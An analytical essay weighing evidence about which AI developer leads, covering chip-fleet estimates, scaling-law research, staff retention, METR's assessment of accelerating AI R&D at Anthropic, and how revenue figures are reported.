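Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains each estimate. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. To convert that into computing power, Epoch needs to know which chips OpenAI uses, because by its figures a gigawatt runs about 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal 1.2 million H100s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches Nvidia's overall sales, with a delay for installation. As a check, it estimates the total from OpenAI's reported cloud bill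 of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, which gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents. The two methods agree well for 2025 but differ by about a third for 2024.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker. It relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI has an interest in how investors see its rival. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. Epoch thinks Anthropic is almost the only user of Amazon's Indiana campus, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million for Anthropic is plausible.

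Epoch starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owns, estimates that 69% were installed and running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business, but has not said how much of either half runs DeepMind's models. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta's share is hard to estimate for the same reason, because its systems for choosing posts and advertisements also need many AI chips.

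OpenAI's lead over Google in the table is therefore slight. If the errors are independent, the ranges imply about a 60% chance that OpenAI really had more computing power. Epoch also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which could add up to 25% to OpenAI's figure, but it counts the equivalent chips for Anthropic.

Even a perfect count of H100-equivalents would measure only the chips' peak rate of arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore serve very different numbers of customers.

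The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were working, and the five developers had about 38% of them. Their share was close to half if installation takes six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concludes that they probably used less than half. The rest is used for other work, such as recommending posts, generating images and running smaller developers' models.

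A developer can grow quickly by renting chips that already exist. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. That equalled a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 and about half of SpaceXAI's.

### Spending in 2026

The order in the table may well have changed since. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. Epoch hasn't published a comparable estimate by developer for 2026, so spending is the best recent evidence.

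In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At those growth rates, Anthropic would need three years to catch up if it started at 42% of OpenAI's spending. But it seems to be closing the gap faster. OpenAI's president said the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about 80% of that average. The true ratio is probably a little lower, because OpenAI's spending was rising during the year.

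However, spending is an imperfect measure of computing power. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate for Colossus 1. Epoch AI thinks Google gets the same computing power for less than half of what others pay to rent Nvidia chips, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Comparing budgets would therefore understate Google's computing power.

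### How much of a model's performance comes from compute?

The argument that compute predicts capability starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from techniques that a developer keeps to itself.

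They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect is the "secret sauce". The remainder covers whatever makes one model better or worse than the same developer's other models.

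The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and the developer about 14%. Almost half remains unexplained by compute, date or developer.

At the frontier, compute looks much more important. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first part of the data, scoring 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last part, scoring 85%. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute, which by itself would account for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They conclude that no company is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

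This is strong evidence about progress over time but much weaker evidence about which of today's frontier developers leads. Those two models differ 5,000-fold in compute, whereas the largest fleet in Epoch's table is less than three times the smallest. If each developer put the same share of its chips into its best model, a threefold advantage would raise a 50% score to only about 59%. The score might rise to only about 56%, because β falls to 0.47 among the larger models from major developers.

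Differences in efficiency can easily outweigh such a small advantage. Some developers needed 61 times as much compute as others to get the same result. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A frontier developer with half its rival's compute could have the better model because one training run went well.

The data can't show which frontier developer is most efficient. The coefficients imply that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, Anthropic nine times and xAI thirteen times, but these estimates are very uncertain. The range within one standard error of OpenAI's estimate is 1.4 to 79 times. The largest efficiency gains also came in small models, not frontier models.

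There are other reasons for caution. Most companies don't publish the training compute of their best models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for 16 models, though compute remained the main driver when those were excluded. They also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, though these now dominate the frontier and use a lot of compute while answering. When the ten reasoning models in their data were included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale.

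Capability also affects compute, because a developer with a good model earns money and can buy more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its quarterly compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the second quarter. Some of the correlation between compute and capability must come from developers that built good models first and bought more compute afterwards.

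### Many chips, weaker models

Meta is the clearest case of a developer whose models fell short of its resources. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI compute, which it used for Llama 4. That model disappointed in 2025, and Meta rebuilt its AI organisation. At the end of the year its AI lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch's central estimate. Yet its first model after that, Muse Spark, trailed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks in April 2026. In July Muse Spark's successor scored 51 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), while Anthropic's Fable 5 had 60.

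SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the same index in July, three points more than Meta's model, although SpaceXAI had only about 60% as much compute as Meta's lab at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI had the fewest chips of the five, so one would expect its models to trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But it had enough to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, which suggests that a shortage of chips was not its main problem.

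Efficient developers can come close to the frontier with far less computing power. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues described China's AI companies as having too little compute to truly reach it. Eight days later Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, within three points of Fable 5. Even if training for benchmarks raised Kimi K3's score, a ranking of developers by chips would hardly have predicted a score so close to the top.

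### A forecast that Meta would overtake Google

Compute was central to a forecast the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 9 July 2026, in which Kan and colleagues called it "very possible" that Meta's models would be better than Google's within six months. In a note to clients that day, the firm went further, predicting that both Meta and SpaceXAI would likely pass Google by the end of the year. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) quoted that note in August and put Google's odds of ever regaining the top at zero.

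SemiAnalysis expected Meta to have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Meta was building five sites of at least a gigawatt each. Satellite images of one in Iowa showed an empty field in May 2025 and a gigawatt under construction a year later. Meta could pay for this from advertising and, unlike Google, had no large cloud business competing for the chips. Google was selling directly to Anthropic more than a fifth of its chip output for the period from mid-2026 to the end of 2027.

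The argument also rested on Meta's staffing. Meta had assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks for its models and had recruited heavily from rivals. Kan and colleagues acknowledged that Meta would use many of the chips for advertising and recommendations. If they counted only the sites they could assign to its AI lab, Meta's training compute was comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, not larger. They warned that Meta's success was "far from guaranteed".

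For a while the forecast looked accurate. Meta's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 43 in April to 51 in July, and by early September Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored Meta's latest model at 59 or more. Google, meanwhile, had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis then switched to the harder version of its index, so the comparison had to start again.

Google's next large model scored 53 on the new version on 30 September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Meta passed it on 12 October, when Muse Wonder Full scored 56 (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Google passed Meta with a new model that scored 59 and took first place overall (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), less than three months after SemiAnalysis called that practically impossible.

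Google at first offered both Argon and Carbon only to selected users, whereas anyone with the right subscription could use Muse Wonder Full, so someone who counted only public models could have considered Meta ahead for longer. But on 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which its paying subscribers could use for coding. It scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Meta's November release, described in its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), was a small, cheap model for routine work, not a competitor to Neon.

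As of 5 December 2026, Google leads Meta by about five points on this index. The public forecast has five weeks left, and "very possible" would be defensible even if Meta doesn't catch up. The prediction that Google had no chance of returning to the top has already proved wrong.

The chips already running did give a clue to this outcome. Epoch's estimates imply a nearly 90% chance that DeepMind had more compute than Meta's lab in December 2025, if the errors are independent. SemiAnalysis relied on what Meta would have a year later, but chips that come online in December can do little for models released in October. This is only one case, and Google's recovery surely had other causes too.

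### From contracts to working chips

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most compute at the end of 2025, and eleven months later they had made the top three models on Artificial Analysis's index. But Anthropic's model ranked above Google's even though Anthropic had less compute. Google had also fallen well behind in the summer without any known loss of chips large enough to explain it. A developer's supply of working chips is therefore a reasonable guide to whether it can compete at the frontier over the next year or so, but a poor guide to whether it will lead.

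The delay comes from several steps. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between about six weeks and six months to go from sale to operation. Training and testing a model then take months more. Meta had its 100,000-chip cluster by the end of 2024 and released Llama 4 the following spring. If the data centre doesn't exist yet, it has to be built first. The Iowa site was still unfinished a year after construction began.

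Signed commitments are weaker evidence of computing power than working chips, because the promised capacity may not be running yet. In late 2025 Meta agreed deals with four cloud companies that would be worth $7–8 billion a year, including about $2.3 billion a year with CoreWeave. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show revenue of $2 billion and only two customers above 10% of it, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full rate. Epoch estimates a 25% chance that none of the capacity in the four deals was working at the end of 2025.

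Larger announcements should be discounted in the same way. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that Meta contracted more than five gigawatts in the first half of 2026. That is over two and a half times what OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025, but it is future capacity. Much of the nearly $700 billion that the biggest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026 is also for future capacity. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) points out that some of it pays for leases and power contracts instead of chips that can run a model today.

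A construction project is more likely to go ahead once it has financing, though financing doesn't make the chips arrive sooner. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. The $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend and OpenAI's $750 billion are less certain, because they will depend heavily on revenue that neither company has earned yet. Developers also don't always keep the capacity they build. SpaceXAI trained and ran its own models at Colossus 1 in 2025, but a year later Anthropic was using the whole site.

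## What do staff and research speed say about who will lead next?

Computing power didn't keep Google near the top in the summer of 2026, and it hasn't put Meta there. To judge models that don't exist yet, forecasters therefore also look at who works for each developer and how fast its research is moving. Information about staff is easier to get than information about research speed, but it is much weaker evidence.

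### Counting researchers

Headcount is the simplest measure, though companies don't all count the same people. "Researcher" in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects. A rival with the same staff would look smaller if it counted only scientists. Total headcount is a worse measure, because it also rises when a company hires salespeople, who don't help develop the next model. Job postings show where a company plans to grow, often months before anyone starts work. But posting an advertisement costs almost nothing, and one advertisement can lead to twenty hires or none.

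Researchers' career choices are more informative because researchers have seen models and results that outsiders haven't. The best-known figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses career profiles and helps its start-ups recruit. It reported in May 2025 that two-year staff retention was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost eleven to one.

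This forecast worked well for Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI by the following spring, but poorly for Google. DeepMind kept its staff nearly as well as Anthropic did, yet Google's models fell well behind in the summer of 2026. The figures are also 19 months old and predate Meta's recruitment drive, so they are weak evidence about the job market today.

Retention depends on money as well as on confidence in the research. Staff who leave before they fully own their shares lose part of their pay, and that loss grows with the company's valuation. Anthropic's flotation could therefore lower its retention even if its models stay the same, because people who can sell their shares have less reason to stay. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies, so more people will move to it than from it even if researchers think no better of it than of its rivals.

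Departures of senior researchers, which get the most attention, have been a bad guide to who will lead next. OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024 and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that September. The same month, it introduced the first reasoning models, which put it at the front of the field. People who leave take their knowledge with them, but the developer keeps its code, its data and most of their colleagues.

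Reported pay offers are the hardest figures to trust. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that these weren't simple signing bonuses. Both men had a stake in what people believed about the offers. Even an accurate figure mostly shows how badly a company wants people, and a developer that has fallen behind may have to pay more to attract them.

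### What Meta's hiring brought

Meta's recruitment drive is the closest thing to a test of whether a developer can buy its way back to the frontier. After Llama 4 disappointed in spring 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg announced it in a memo on 30 June, in which he named eleven recruits, seven of them from OpenAI, and set a target of reaching the frontier "in the next year or so".

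A year later, Meta hadn't met its target. Muse Spark and its July successor were still well behind the best models. By October, though, Muse Wonder Full was within three points of the Google model that took first place on Artificial Analysis's index later that month. On a generous reading of "or so", Meta nearly met the target after fifteen months.

The hiring probably helped, but it's hard to say how much, because Meta was also adding computing power and had assigned thousands of its existing engineers to write training tasks. Headcount would have been a misleading guide. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the lab but spared the group that contained many of its new recruits, so the lab shrank a few months before its models improved.

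OpenAI slipped behind Google and then Anthropic in the months after Meta recruited a group of its senior researchers, which fits the idea that departures hurt a developer. But by November 2026 OpenAI was level with Anthropic at the top of Epoch's index, while Meta was still behind both. A well-funded developer can apparently recover from such a loss within about a year. Moves like these are early signs of a company's intentions, especially when a whole team goes, but they don't determine who will lead.

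### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Research speed is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, because it measures what staff and chips produce together. The most detailed outside evidence on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

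METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it previously made in almost 23.

| Estimate | Anthropic's pace compared with before | What the figure reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, 95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
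| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different statistical assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | A wider set of models in the data |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Benchmarks together with evidence the public can't see |

The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval doesn't cover the choice of which models to include, and most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR's team was not unanimous about the overall judgment. The benchmarks are also a problem because Anthropic's newest models are starting to saturate them.

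METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. The narrower analysis may score Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case adding the rivals' models distorts the estimate and 1.9 is closer. Dividing 1.9 by 1.4 would not give Anthropic's advantage, because 1.4 is not an estimate of how fast OpenAI or Google is improving.

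METR's finding is narrower than the news coverage suggested. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can check the answer, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

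The data on unreleased models also changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend. An earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR included them.

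### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the company did this so that confidential details would not help its rivals speed up. The redactions covered key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers still have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

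Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible: if some technique is making its research faster, a precise description would help OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on these grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. A company that can redact such details could also remove evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. METR reduces this worry by reporting that it saw the redacted evidence when it reached its conclusions. It also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

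METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

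Anthropic has its own reasons to care whether the speedup is just below or just above a factor of two. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had said "about two".

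A doubling matters because it is one of the thresholds at which Anthropic's safety policy promises a delay if the company is clearly in the lead. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

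### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

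*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous author, offers a rival explanation in a comment added after METR's report. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist reads Epoch's public data as showing that only OpenAI sped up then, and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. On this reading, each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic learned to train reasoning models on a large scale a year after OpenAI did.

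This is a good objection, and METR's own view of late 2025 is compatible with it. The disagreement is mainly about why Anthropic is still progressing at the faster rate. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI should have sped up a second time in 2026, because its researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, which are models that write and run code on their own. OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does suggest that its underlying models improved much faster in 2026, but that measure isn't comparable with an index of benchmarks. The passages Anthropic redacted include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

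Both explanations imply that Anthropic is now improving faster than it used to. nostalgebraist thinks it is also improving faster than OpenAI, because its earlier pace was already a little higher. The two explanations have different implications for the future. A new training method gives a developer a single increase in speed, which rivals can match once they learn the method. AI that helps build better AI could keep raising the speed, and the developer with the best internal model would benefit most.

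People still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of training on its own, although staff described early signs that this might change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Why busier researchers aren't proportionally faster

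No other developer has had an assessment like METR's, so comparisons usually rely on how much a developer's researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. OpenAI bases the daily figures on the prices customers pay, which may differ from its own costs. Its research organisation now gets 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work, which is another reason to distrust headcount as a measure of research effort.

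Spending on the agents shows that researchers find them worth using, but an all-night run on a failed idea adds as much to the total as a successful one. OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

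Lines of code are even easier to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week on code and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the week's work takes 65% of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. People are also more likely to write code they would once have skipped when it takes less effort.

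Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. It examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated that in the second quarter of 2026, they produced more on 8% of their working days than an experienced engineer could in 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

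Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are weak evidence. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Today's agents are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial still gives reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In October 2026, Anthropic employees reported through emoji reactions in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

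More formal surveys can go wrong too. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence, because the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough, and the sample was too small. For example, if none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can do a job, as many as 17% of all employees could still think so, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but based on other evidence. Because the survey supported a claim that the model was not very capable, its faults could have hidden an acceleration in research as easily as exaggerated one.

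A twelvefold gain in staff productivity and a doubling of the pace of progress could nevertheless both be real. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the developer's methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. If they used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the total.

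Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times as much.

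The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. Making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour if the exponent on labour is 0.5, but almost four times if it is 0.7 and 21 times if it is 0.3. The staff polls therefore neither confirm Cotra's figure nor contradict METR's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how strong such claims are. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would gladly give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered that very unlikely at the time.

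### A faster rate or a higher score?

Current scores and nearly finished models matter most for predicting who will lead over the next few months. Over a year or more, a difference in research speed should matter more, particularly when the leaders are as close as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November 2026. Even a small difference would then produce a clear leader if it lasted.

Nobody can measure research speed well enough to predict who will lead. Suppose two developers are level today. The first used to gain 10 points a year, and the second now gains 14. If the first has sped up by a factor of 1.3, it will be one point behind in a year. If it has sped up by a factor of three, it will be 16 points ahead. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic had sped up by either factor.

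A developer's research speed also changes over time. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, even though OpenAI's trend in the year after its first reasoning models suggested a lasting lead. Meta trails Google again, after rapid gains in the summer of 2026 made the forecast that it would pass Google look sound. Fast progress is good evidence that a developer will lead only if the cause of that speed will last and rivals can't soon copy it. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could copy some of what it does, since it redacted the details for that reason.

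There is also no comparable figure for any other developer. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026, but they tested how well the company monitors its AI agents, not how fast its research is going. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research, not the research inside each company. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, made before Claude Mythos Preview was announced, put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic is improving faster than it did in 2024 and 2025, but it can't show that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google.

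## Do revenue and numbers of users measure leadership?

Research speed is hard to see from outside a company. Revenue is much easier to see, especially since Anthropic went public, because public companies have to publish their accounts. Revenue and user numbers measure a market lead by definition. Whether they are also evidence of a capability lead depends on why customers choose one model over another. But the figures people compare often measure different things, so that needs checking first.

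### Recognised revenue and run rates

Recognised revenue is what a company earned in a past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 in advance for a year's subscription, the company adds $100 to its recognised revenue each month as it delivers the service. Run-rate revenue, or annualised revenue, is the revenue from a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a year.

A fast-growing company's annual revenue and run rate can differ greatly. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Yet it started 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Both figures can be right, because the run rate reflects only revenue at the end of the year.

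Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, then adding the results, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company reported a run rate of $81 billion for 31 October. Usage charges of $5.4 billion and subscriptions of $0.9 billion, both invented figures, would give that total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) includes the company's warnings that the figure rests on internal data no outsider has verified, and that it is neither revenue under US accounting rules nor a forecast.

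One good month can raise a run rate a lot. Willison (2026) calculated that an extra half a billion dollars of sales in a month would add $6 billion to the annual figure. Willison also gives a good reason to believe that Anthropic doesn't invent its figures: the company included them in its fundraising announcements, and lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. But Anthropic could still choose a month that makes its revenue look high.

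### The same sales, two totals

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which keeps part of the money. Suppose two developers each sell $100 million of services directly and another $100 million through a cloud provider that keeps 16%. If one developer reports its cloud sales gross, it counts everything customers paid and reports $200 million in revenue. If the other reports them net, it subtracts the provider's share and reports $184 million.

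| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $100 million | $100 million |
| Sales through the cloud provider | $100 million | $84 million |
| Reported revenue | $200 million | $184 million |
| Cloud provider's cut, shown as a cost | $16 million | None |
| Left for the developer | $184 million | $184 million |

The two businesses are identical, but one reports 9% more revenue. If the cloud provider kept 80%, they would report $200 million and $120 million.

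US accounting rules permit developers to report revenue gross or net, depending on their role in the sale. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, cites the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who explains that it matters who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic reports gross, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The research firm Futurum, in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, objects that Anthropic's practice inflates its headline figures relative to those of companies that report net. This is a fair warning about comparing companies, but it doesn't make Anthropic's own figure wrong.

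Net reporting would also have a modest effect on Anthropic's revenue. Reuters calculated that sales through cloud partners made up half of the company's revenue last year, and that it pays those partners about 16% of what it earns from these sales. If both proportions still held, subtracting the payments would lower its reported revenue by about 8%.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026

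| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (31 October) | Almost $50 billion (September) |
| Origin of the figures | Securities filing | Figures for investors, which the press obtained |

Anthropic's figures are stronger evidence than OpenAI's. Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its run rate in a later filing, and false statements in either would expose it to legal action. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on a person familiar with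 what OpenAI told investors.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reads the filing as a possible sign of pressure on prices, since price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. But adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only to 52%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown.

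The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million. It attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Neither expense is evidence that customers were losing interest in its models.

The title of *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) indicates that OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion is an adjusted figure, so it isn't directly comparable. Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charge. The gap between the two companies' finances is therefore wide whichever figures are used.

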